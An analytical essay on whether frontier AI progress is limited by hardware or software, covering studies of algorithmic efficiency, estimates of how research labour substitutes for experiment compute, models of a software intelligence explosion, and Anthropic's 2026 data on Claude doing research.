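*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the classic reply to the software-first argument. It concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers usually work as if computing power were fixed, so they improve their programs by building in their own knowledge. But far more computing power soon becomes available, and methods that can use it do better.

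Suppose one team writes a thousand grammar rules into a translation program, while another builds a program that learns from examples. The rule-based program may translate better this year. But if compute grows fourfold a year, the learning program will have 64 times as much after three years, while the rules will be no better.

In his essay, Sutton argues for choosing methods that keep improving as hardware grows. A learning program is software too, so his argument is consistent with research on methods.

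Sutton attributed the growth in computing power to its falling cost, which should in time help everyone. But Epoch AI reports that AI chips improve by 49% a year, and at that rate a fixed budget buys only 3.3 times as much compute after three years. The training compute of frontier models grows 125-fold in that time, mostly because developers spend more. The methods he recommends therefore now favour developers with a lot of money.

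### How a saving can grow with compute

A graph can show training compute along the bottom and a model's avoidable loss up the side, with each step on either axis multiplying the amount by ten. Each training method then appears as a roughly straight line that slopes downward, because more compute reduces the loss. The horizontal distance between two lines shows how much less compute the better method needs to reach the same loss.

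If the lines are parallel, the better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If its line is steeper, the distance grows towards the right, and so does the saving. For an old and a new method,

old avoidable loss = a ÷ C^α

new avoidable loss = b ÷ C^β

where C is training compute and the other letters are constants. Setting the two losses equal gives

saving = k × C^(1 − α/β)

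where C is now the compute the old method would need, and k is a constant that depends on a, b and β. If α and β are equal, the saving is always k. If β is larger, the saving grows with C.

In this invented example, one new method always saves two-thirds of the compute. The other method has a steeper line, with α three-quarters of β, and saves nothing at 10^16 FLOP.

| Compute the old method would need | Saving with a parallel line | Saving with a steeper line |
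|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 3× | 1× |
| 10^20 FLOP | 3× | 10× |
| 10^24 FLOP | 3× | 100× |

A laboratory that tested both methods only at 10^16 FLOP would choose the wrong one for a large model. If a developer kept using the steeper method while scaling from 10^20 to 10^24 FLOP, its measured software efficiency would rise tenfold without any new invention.

### Accounting for a 22,000-fold gain

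*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by a team led by Hans Gundlach at MIT, tested whether this had happened with language models. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implied that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given result about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team tried to identify which innovations produced that gain.

They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a model to see how much it matters. They trained small models with different components and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same loss. Most changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate reductions gave a factor of 21.7, but the changes together reduced compute by only a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the type of network many language models used before the Transformer. Multiplying separate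 gains can overstate the combined gain because innovations can partly solve the same problem.

Adding generous published estimates of the gains from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, raised the total to about 76-fold. That left a factor of 290 unexplained.

The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes. To reach a fairly easy target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, and to reach a harder one it needed 29 times as much, so the Transformer's scaling line was steeper. They also compared a modern Transformer with one that lacked several later improvements, and their lines were almost parallel.

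The 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data also produced savings that grow with scale. The old and new rules gave similar results for small models, but large models built under the old rule had too many parameters and too little training text.

The next table extends these results to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, the team's figure for a typical notable model in 2023. Shares are on a logarithmic scale.

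| Innovation | Saving | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Innovations whose saving does not grow with scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| Together | 3,360× | 100% |

By this account, two innovations produced 88% of the gain, and much of their benefit appeared only as developers trained larger models. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might have been 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that the team attributes to hardware over ten years.

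The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. If a developer trains ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers without changing the method, their efficiency appears to grow 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

The study's weakest part is its extrapolation. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 result depends on the lines staying straight over another 100,000-fold increase in compute. Researchers have also tuned Transformers far more carefully than LSTMs, and better-tuned LSTMs might have done better at large sizes. An earlier version of the study, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, gave a total of 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure.

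The finding that two innovations account for most of the gain is more robust than the estimate of the total. It holds even if the difference in slope is 25% larger or smaller than measured. But the study shows only that growth in compute could have produced most of the measured progress. It leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained and does not cover post-training or anything after 2023. Epoch AI pointed out in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent innovations do not explain that improvement well.

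### How much of the gain came from data

Better training data could explain such gains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models that combined one year's published model design with another year's public training data, for every year from 2019 to 2025. They tested the models on ten fairly easy question sets. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed 12-fold compared with the oldest, and the newest model design reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 15-fold, again much less than the product of the two reductions.

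Better data thus seems to be a form of software progress that works on little hardware. At $3 an hour, a run of that size costs about $28. But small models may benefit most from careful filtering, because they have little room for useless text. A large model can absorb more, and overly strict filtering forces it to train on the same text many times, which works less well than using more text of lower average quality.

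Patel and Han also argue that much research on model design was meant mainly to make large amounts of compute usable, by keeping long runs stable and stopping memory from running out, rather than to save compute. A test on small models shows little of that benefit, and a laboratory without large clusters has little use for such innovations.

Some methods also need a good enough model to start from. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, explains that reinforcement learning began to work for language models once they could already solve some of the problems. A model that never finds a right answer gets no reward to learn from. Larger training runs and better data both helped models reach that point.

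### What it costs to develop an innovation

An innovation that yields gains only on a large cluster may still be cheap to discover. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. The last column below converts his estimates into the cost of renting H100s, assuming $3 per GPU-hour and 30% of peak speed.

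| Innovation | What it does | Compute for the experiments | Rent today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9.0×10^18 FLOP | $25 |
| AdamW | Adjusts the model's parameters during training | 1.8×10^19 FLOP | $49 |
| Transformer | Architecture of most language models | 4.0×10^19 FLOP | $112 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps values inside the model in a stable range | 1.4×10^20 FLOP | $385 |
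| FlashAttention | Speeds up the Transformer's central calculation | 6.2×10^20 FLOP | $1,750 |

The Transformer experiments ran on eight GPUs that together were slower than one H100. If the estimates are right, repeating the experiments now would cost about as much as a textbook.

A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation, because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers can check them without training a whole model. Some still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, which spreads the memory needed for training over many GPUs, used hardware with the combined speed of about 50 H100s.

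Barnett found that the compute used to develop innovations grew 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding those that needed almost no computation. If that continued, the median innovation in 2028 would need about 10^24 FLOP, which would cost $2.8 million at the same rental price. A frontier developer could easily afford that, but few university groups could.

These estimates leave out failed experiments and earlier work that led to the idea. They also usually leave out the later tests that showed an innovation still worked in large models, which may have used far more compute than the first experiments. But researchers with less compute would probably have designed experiments that needed less, so the published amounts are not strict minimums.

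### What small tests reveal about limits on hardware

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts innovations by whether their benefits depend on large amounts of compute. It estimates from the original papers that the Transformer reduced the compute needed 20- to 50-fold and mixture-of-experts models reduced it 7- to 11-fold, and it classes both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent innovations on its list each reduced the compute needed less than twofold.

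They then tested several innovations on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A saving below 1 means the innovation made training less efficient.

| Change | Class | Saving, 50 million parameters | Saving, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
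| Rotary position embeddings | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

The two compute-dependent changes did better in the larger model, as expected, though neither beat the baseline still. But the savings from the changes that supposedly don't depend on compute shrank. If they kept shrinking at that rate, the changes would save nothing in a frontier model. Two model sizes are too few to show a trend, however, and Gundlach's team found nearly parallel lines for a similar group of changes.

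The three studies differ on how much restricting hardware, through export controls or a legal cap, would slow progress. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that limits would slow progress but could not stop it. Barnett is more doubtful that limits would work. A cap at eight H100s, or at the compute used to train GPT-2, would still have allowed about half of the innovations he listed, and he thinks export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. Gundlach's team expects limits on compute to slow algorithmic progress substantially if most gains depend on scale.

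Barnett counts every innovation equally, so his result is weak evidence of how much progress a cap would allow. If a few innovations produce most of the gain, progress under the cap depends on which half remains possible. A laboratory with eight H100s could have invented the Transformer, but it could not have trained a model large enough to get a 352-fold saving from it. It might also have rejected the Transformer after a disappointing small test. Hardware limits therefore probably restrict the use and testing of new methods more than their invention.

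### Developers with a tenth of the compute

If software alone set the pace, companies with few chips should sometimes lead. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai are two such companies. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as both combined, according to Epoch AI.

DeepSeek has produced important innovations, including multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, and GRPO, a method of reinforcement learning. But Google and OpenAI, which have far more compute, developed the Transformer, modern large language models and the first reasoning models. This fits the view that innovation needs hardware, though rich companies can also hire more of the best researchers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

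Copying is often quicker than inventing. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 used about 4×10^24 FLOP, compared with a very rough guess of ten times as much for o1. But copying published methods can help large companies as well as poorer ones.

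Training on a stronger model's answers gives followers a clearer advantage. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens that way, far more than the about 4 billion that were enough to transfer much of R1's reasoning ability to other models. The transfer was less complete for smaller models. R1 scored 79.8% on a competition mathematics test, while a model with 32 billion parameters trained on its answers scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

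Epoch AI guesses that this method makes up for only part of a tenfold shortage of compute. The best open-weight models, which come from Chinese developers, were still some months behind the frontier in late 2026.

To judge how well these developers use their compute, one can work out how far behind they should be. Suppose a follower always has a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good software. Its lag is then the time in which the leader's effective compute grows tenfold:

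lag in years = ln(10) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

The lag is about ten months if compute grows fivefold a year and software efficiency threefold, and seven months if software efficiency grows tenfold. A lag of some months is therefore roughly what we would expect if these developers had software as efficient as their rivals', so it does not show that a shortage of chips has made them much better at saving compute.

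This calculation assumes that the follower's largest training runs are also a tenth of the leader's size, which may be wrong because a company with a small budget can put a larger share of it into one run. The true lag may also be longer than benchmarks suggest, because models trained on another model's answers can do better on familiar tests than in ordinary use, and because frontier developers can leave their strongest models unreleased.

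The gap could also have causes other than compute, such as higher pay in the US. Some Chinese developers may also be aiming for low prices more than the highest capability. More compute does not guarantee a better model, and Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size.

The difference in hardware may soon grow, because US companies are building much larger clusters while export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. If the lag then lengthens, that will be better evidence that hardware matters than the present lag is. But US developers also use their own AI agents for research, so larger training runs might not be the cause of a longer lag.

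### Why better software can raise demand for hardware

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many commentators predicted that efficient methods would reduce the demand for chips. Whether they do depends on how much more customers buy in response. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed for a task. If customers then buy three times as many tasks, total compute use rises by 50%. If they buy only 50% more, it falls by 25%.

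Epoch AI argued soon afterwards that efficiency would raise spending on compute, for two reasons. First, a method that also works in the largest models makes each large training run more valuable, so developers have more reason to pay for one. DeepSeek-V3's main innovations should help the largest models, whereas training small models on the answers of large ones mostly makes existing abilities cheaper. Second, cheaper AI can replace other things that companies buy, especially human labor.

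In support, Epoch AI notes that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving quickly. Spending can therefore rise even as algorithms become more efficient, but the efficiency gains may not have caused the rise. Companies might have spent even more if algorithms had improved less.

In other markets, greater efficiency has had mixed effects on total consumption. More efficient use of water has often increased it, while more efficient cars have mostly just saved fuel. US spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, then fell as a share of GDP. Spending on AI could follow the same path once most people have all the AI they want. Epoch AI expects much more growth if AI can replace workers, because wages make up about 60% of US GDP and computing hardware only about 0.6%.

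The rental market of 2026 fits the prediction that efficiency raises demand. The price of a given level of capability kept falling, but rents for both old and new chips rose. Other causes contributed to the rise in rents, including expensive memory and delays in building new clusters.

If better software does raise demand, proponents of the software-first argument cannot treat the price of hardware as fixed. Suppose every developer learns a method that doubles the work a GPU-hour can do, and their bidding raises rents by 50%. A laboratory with a fixed budget then gets a third fewer GPU-hours, so its effective compute rises by only 33%. If it had kept the method secret, rents would have risen much less and it would have gained nearly the full doubling.

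## Whether more research labour can replace compute

A laboratory that cannot get more chips can hire more researchers or use AI agents to do some of their work. Extra labour can reduce the compute needed for experiments, because people with more time choose better tests, try ideas on smaller models and stop hopeless runs early. But the remaining tests still need compute, and researchers disagree about how much more progress extra labour can produce when the supply of chips for experiments is fixed.

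### A production function for research

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine. The one in this debate is

Y = (a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Y is research output in a given period, K is experiment compute and L is research labour. All three are relative to today's amounts, so each starts at 1. The weight a measures how much compute matters today. At a = 0.5, 1% more of either input raises output by about 0.5%. The exponent ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other, which economists usually express as the elasticity of substitution:

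σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)

Suppose a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, so σ is about 0.71, and a laboratory increases its labour tenfold without adding chips. L^ρ falls from 1 to 0.40. The average of 1 and 0.40 is 0.70, so output rises to 0.70^(−2.5), or about 2.4 times its original level. If labour grows without limit, L^ρ falls to zero and output approaches 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7 times its original level, which is the most this laboratory could achieve by adding researchers alone.

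Output has such a ceiling whenever σ is below 1, and economists then call the inputs complements. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^a × L^(1−a), and the ceiling disappears. Above 1 the inputs are substitutes, and research could continue with no experiment compute. The table shows research output with a = 0.5 and fixed compute.

| σ | ρ | 10× labour | 100× labour | 1,000× labour | Unlimited labour |
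|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4× | 3.9× | 4.9× | 5.7× |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8× | 6.0× | 10× | 32× |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2× | 10× | 32× | No limit |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3× | 30× | 266× | No limit |

With ten times the labour, the highest output across the values of σ is less than twice the lowest. We would therefore learn little about σ from seeing a laboratory double its staff, even though σ makes a very large difference to output at 1,000 times the labour. The ceiling also depends on the weight a. If a is two-thirds, close to compute's share of research spending, the ceiling in the first row falls from 5.7 to 2.8.

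Thousandfold increases in research labour are relevant because of a hypothetical software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software. These improvements provide more or better AI researchers, so progress keeps accelerating on the same chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can do this research, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. If σ is below 1, a shortage of compute for experiments could stop the acceleration.

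### What developers' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for frontier AI research. They assembled data on DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. They assumed that each firm chose the cheapest mix of staff and research compute for the research it wanted to do. In that case,

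ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

Suppose the price of compute halves while wages stay the same. If σ is 0.5, the firm buys 41% more compute per employee, so its spending on compute per employee falls. If σ is 2, it buys four times as much compute per employee, so that spending doubles.

Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and developers increased their use of it so much that its share of their spending rose. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make them strong substitutes.

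They then replaced compute with the number of experiments a firm could run near the size of its frontier models:

near-frontier experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

Here x accounts for what researchers can learn from smaller experiments. If they can learn enough from one a thousandth the size of the training run, x is 1,000. This version gave a σ of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the firm can also run more experiments.

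### Why larger experiments reverse the answer

In a hypothetical example, the price of an operation falls by 90% over several years, while the largest training run grows 1,000-fold. An experiment using 1% of that run's compute now costs 100 times as much. Wages have not changed, and the developer spends a larger share of its budget on compute.

The developer's accounts support opposite conclusions depending on whether research needs compute in general or near-frontier experiments. Compute in general became cheaper, so the developer's shift in spending towards it suggests that compute can replace labour. Near-frontier experiments became much more expensive, and the developer would hardly have shifted its spending towards them if researchers could easily take their place.

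Which version is right depends on how far researchers can shrink an experiment and still trust the result, which probably varies with the subject. For example, filtering training data already saves compute in small models, while some post-training methods work only in large ones. Whitfill and Wu say their data fit the compute version better. But adding training compute to the equation changed the estimate of σ, which should not have happened if that version were correct.

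Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI's research spending in 2024 was a third of its training spending and applied that ratio to every firm and year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed.

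One reader calculated that their method puts OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 at about $30 million, although the company spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. Whitfill replied, correctly, that such an error does not bias σ if it is unrelated to prices, but nobody knows whether it is.

The other data are also rough. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The regressions use 27 observations, one per firm per year, though the years listed for the four firms add up to only 25.

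Firms may also have failed to choose the cheapest mix of labour and compute. Another reader guessed that Anthropic would gain more from doubling its researchers than from doubling its GPUs, even though it spends more on compute. That could happen if a company cannot take on new staff quickly, and its spending would then be a poor guide to σ.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimates with different data and methods:

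| Test | σ, compute version | σ, experiments version |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Using local wages to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the last row is an exception. Its elasticity of 0.89 implies that labour and compute are complements, though with a standard error of 0.10 the true value could be 1. The adjustment in that row probably treats better algorithms as a further fall in the price of compute, because a calculation that does this, with software efficiency doubling every eight months, also gives 0.89. The evidence for easy substitution is therefore weaker than the main estimate suggests. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Whitfill,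 Wu, Cunningham and other colleagues call these findings inconclusive.

### The estimate from manufacturing

Before that study, people had to borrow estimates from other industries. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* cites a 2014 estimate by Oberfield and Raval that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. At that value, it argues, a software-only acceleration would stall before efficiency improved tenfold. It adds that libraries and coding tools have already automated much of the programming in research without an explosion of progress. Epoch AI admits that this evidence is poor and that AI research could be an exception, but considers a software-only explosion unlikely by default.

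Tom Davidson answered this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). His simplest objection is that such studies observe about twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, while an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by thousands or more. This is a good reason to distrust the 0.7 figure, but it doesn't provide a better estimate.

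Davidson also points out that factory studies measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher matched the company's best employee instead of its median one. If this small survey's estimate is right, better researchers could raise output above the 5.7-fold ceiling in the first example without more compute.

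Elasticities also tend to be higher over longer periods, because firms find new ways of working that use more of whichever input is plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganize their work in days or weeks. The sceptic can reply that finding a better way to do research is itself research and may also need experiments.

Davidson also argues that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If an algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. Labour and effective compute then both grow, so it matters less that one is a poor substitute for the other. When readers raised this point, Whitfill and Wu agreed that it weakens the case for a bottleneck in the compute version of their model.

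Better algorithms do not overcome the compute limit in the experiments version, because they improve the largest training runs and the experiments equally, so the ratio between the two stays the same. A developer could avoid this by holding the capability of its largest models fixed and training them with less and less compute. It would become more efficient for a while, but its models would not become more capable.

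Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over ten years, without the slowdown in algorithmic progress that would be expected if those experiments were essential. But the number of AI researchers grew over the same years, and their work may have made up for some of the missing experiments.

Finally, Davidson considers a low ceiling on the speed-up implausible. Published estimates of ρ in the wider economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which with a = 0.5 would put the maximum speed-up somewhere between 2 and 100 times. He thinks unlimited superintelligent researchers would probably raise the pace at least 30-fold, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. This is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could believe the ceiling is low.

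He expects compute to matter little early in an explosion for values within his range. But in the table above, the two ends of that range differ threefold at 1,000 times the labour. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

### Greenblatt's objection from past growth

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected to the formula itself. By his estimate, the compute available for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in the 13 years since AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, while research labour had grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. He argued that if the two were poor substitutes, such unequal growth should have left one of them nearly worthless.

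Assuming a low elasticity of substitution between compute and labour leads to implausible results. Suppose a = 0.5, ρ = −0.4 and the two inputs are in balance today. In 2012, with a hundred-millionth of today's compute and a thousandth of the labour, doubling the number of researchers would have raised output by less than 1%. If the inputs were in balance in 2012 instead, doubling compute today would add less than 1%, and developers would be wasting tens of billions of dollars. A low elasticity also implies that compute's share of research budgets should fall as chips get cheaper, but it has grown.

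Davidson found this a convincing argument against a low elasticity of substitution between labour and raw compute. The best reply is again to count near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, because their number has changed far less. He guesses that useful labour, after allowing for duplicated work and less able recruits, has grown only about tenfold over the past decade. With ρ = −0.4, if labour starts in balance with experiments and grows tenfold relative to them, 1% more labour still adds about 0.28% to output, down from 0.5%.

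Greenblatt then imagined a company with OpenAI's resources but much worse staff. Its employees think a tenth as fast, and its best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. He expected it to progress perhaps ten times more slowly. If so, it would be odd if staff who were ten times faster than today's, and all as good as today's best, brought little further gain, because the returns to better labour would have to run out at just the level human researchers happen to have reached.

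Davidson called this probably the strongest argument against the experiments version, but not a decisive one. The slow company would have no use for more chips, because its staff could not keep up with the ones it had, whereas real researchers ask for more. The coincidence is also less surprising than it looks, because a firm that is free to adjust its spending will buy chips until they are no longer much scarcer than staff. It would therefore tend to end up near a balance however good its researchers were.

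### When better software adds to research labour

The production function describes a single period, but an explosion would depend on how each period's discoveries affect the next. Economists study this with models based on the work of Charles Jones. A common form is

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

where A is software efficiency, E is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ how much extra effort speeds up the search. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that effort grows in proportion to software efficiency. Growth then accelerates if the returns to research, r = λ ÷ β, exceed 1.

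Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* has its best data on Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its estimate of r for Stockfish is about 0.83, which means that doubling research effort eventually makes the software 1.78 times as efficient. Efficiency would have to double to sustain the acceleration, so progress would slow down. But the standard error is 0.15, so the true value of r could be above 1. The median estimates for four other kinds of software were above 1, but each relied on a single data point for progress.

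This form of the model leaves out experiment compute. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, added it using figures for OpenAI. They put the growth of software efficiency at 1.1 a year in natural logarithms, research compute at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. With compute responsible for about two-thirds of research effort,

r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.95

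If compute stops growing and σ is 1, only labour, which makes up a third of the research effort, can increase, and the effective return falls to about 0.32. The same adjustment also brings the other central estimates below 1. Fixed compute could therefore prevent an explosion even if there were no hard limit on what more labour could achieve.

Davidson, by contrast, thinks the returns are comfortably high enough at σ = 1, so he and Epoch AI disagree about r as well as about substitution. Dividing r by three would also be too large a reduction if better software reduces the compute that experiments need. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also holds experiment compute constant, and lets AI labour grow in proportion to the level of software.

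A model posted on an online forum separates three effects of new ideas when physical compute is fixed: further ideas become harder to find, the same compute produces more, and AI researchers become more effective. Suppose doubling the stock of ideas makes the next proportional gain 1.5 times as hard. If the doubling also raises output 1.1-fold through better use of compute and 1.2-fold through better AI researchers, output rises 1.32-fold in total. That is less than 1.5, so progress slows. If better researchers instead raise output 1.5-fold, the total is 1.65-fold and progress accelerates.

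The post is right that one period's elasticity is not enough to tell whether this loop accelerates. But the model assumes that σ is 1, because it multiplies compute by labour. The model also depends on how much new ideas improve AI researchers, which nobody has been able to measure.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between research tasks, some of which only humans can do. In its model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough and software efficiency, which determines how many AI researchers each chip can support, rises fast enough. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, and efficiency was more likely to be the obstacle. The model includes only the compute used to run AI researchers, so a shortage of chips for experiments would lower the 49% figure.

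Without choosing a production function, Cunningham and colleagues ask how much research productivity rises when AI gains one point on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if the rise were at least 15%. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a rise of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and this figure has been increasing. A compute bottleneck would lower it, because better AI would add less and less to research while researchers waited for chips to run experiments.

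### Research that has to happen in sequence

Adding researchers might not speed up research even when chips are plentiful. If a project needs ten experiments of ten days each, and researchers need each result to design the next experiment, the project takes at least 100 days. A thousand times as many researchers might find a plan with fewer steps, but they could not run the tenth experiment before the ninth. More chips may not shorten each experiment much either.

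The usual Jones-style models set no limit on how fast progress can be in a given week if enough researchers work on it. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, proposes adding one. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. For example, two teams that write the same paper achieve no more than one team would. Trammell calls the means of dividing and combining the work "parallelization technology", and gives the example of systems that coordinate teams of AI agents.

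The outcome depends on how fast this technology improves:

- If it keeps pace with research labour and other inputs, the conventional models still apply.
- If it falls behind those inputs but improves faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, only more slowly.
- If it improves just fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once, without continuing acceleration.

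AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs immediately. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time gain. But copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, so a million of them may duplicate a lot of work. Nobody has measured these effects well. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period.

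### If compute grows more slowly

In their November 2025 forecast of AI time horizons, Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress depends only on compute. This assumption ties growth in the time horizon to growth in compute and rules out a software intelligence explosion. Their forecast delay for month-long tasks is four years at a 50% success rate and seven years at 80%, because AI reaches the higher rate later and more of the wait falls in the years of slow growth.

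As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in each family share nearly the same training methods. Time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, roughly as the theory requires, though it levelled off somewhat in the largest models. If that levelling off is real, slower compute growth would delay models' ability to do week-long tasks by seven years instead of two. The comparison supports the link between training compute and capability, but it cannot show whether compute or labour limits the discovery of better algorithms, because methods barely varied within each family.

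In an appendix, they add human researchers to the model, with σ equal to 1. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They seem to have given labour the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill estimated for compute. With a weight of one-third for labour, the reduction in horizon growth would be closer to 50%.

The corrected version also implies that if compute growth halved, research labour would have to grow more than 40-fold a year to keep the time horizon on its old path. This assumes that compute had been growing about 3.7-fold a year, Ho and Whitfill's rate, and staff 1.6-fold, the rate in the appendix. Much of the reason is that compute is also used to train the models, so slower growth in training compute would hold them back even if researchers could replace every experiment.

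Human staff could not grow that fast, though the labour of AI agents might for a time. The forecast also started from a time horizon that doubled about every seven months. METR's later measurements, cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, show it doubling every 131 days since 2023. Unless compute growth sped up by as much, something other than compute must have contributed to the faster doubling.

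## How much AI and compute each sped up research at Anthropic

Anthropic in 2026 is the closest public case to a real test of these models. Its AI, Claude, now writes most of the company's code and does a growing share of its research, so research labour has grown much faster than hiring alone would allow. Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, whereas the extra labour should have achieved little if a shortage of chips for experiments strictly limited progress. But the company was also buying a great deal of compute, and people disagree about how much of the acceleration came from AI rather than chips.

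### How much of the work Claude does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In March, the company asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which Anthropic also considers somewhat too high.

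Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. In one test, it tries to speed up the code that trains a small model. Its average speed-up rose from threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Claude agents also worked on an open problem in AI safety. Two researchers had closed 23% of a performance gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% of it using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

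Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude was leading 26% of the company's research work by August. IT之家 reports that the company took about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude studied how staff did the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's role in them. Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work from high-level instructions while people supervise. In August, it led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it without people.

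These ratings come from Claude itself. The share of tasks also doesn't measure the share of research value, because the tasks that people still lead, such as choosing which experiments to run, may matter more than the rest.

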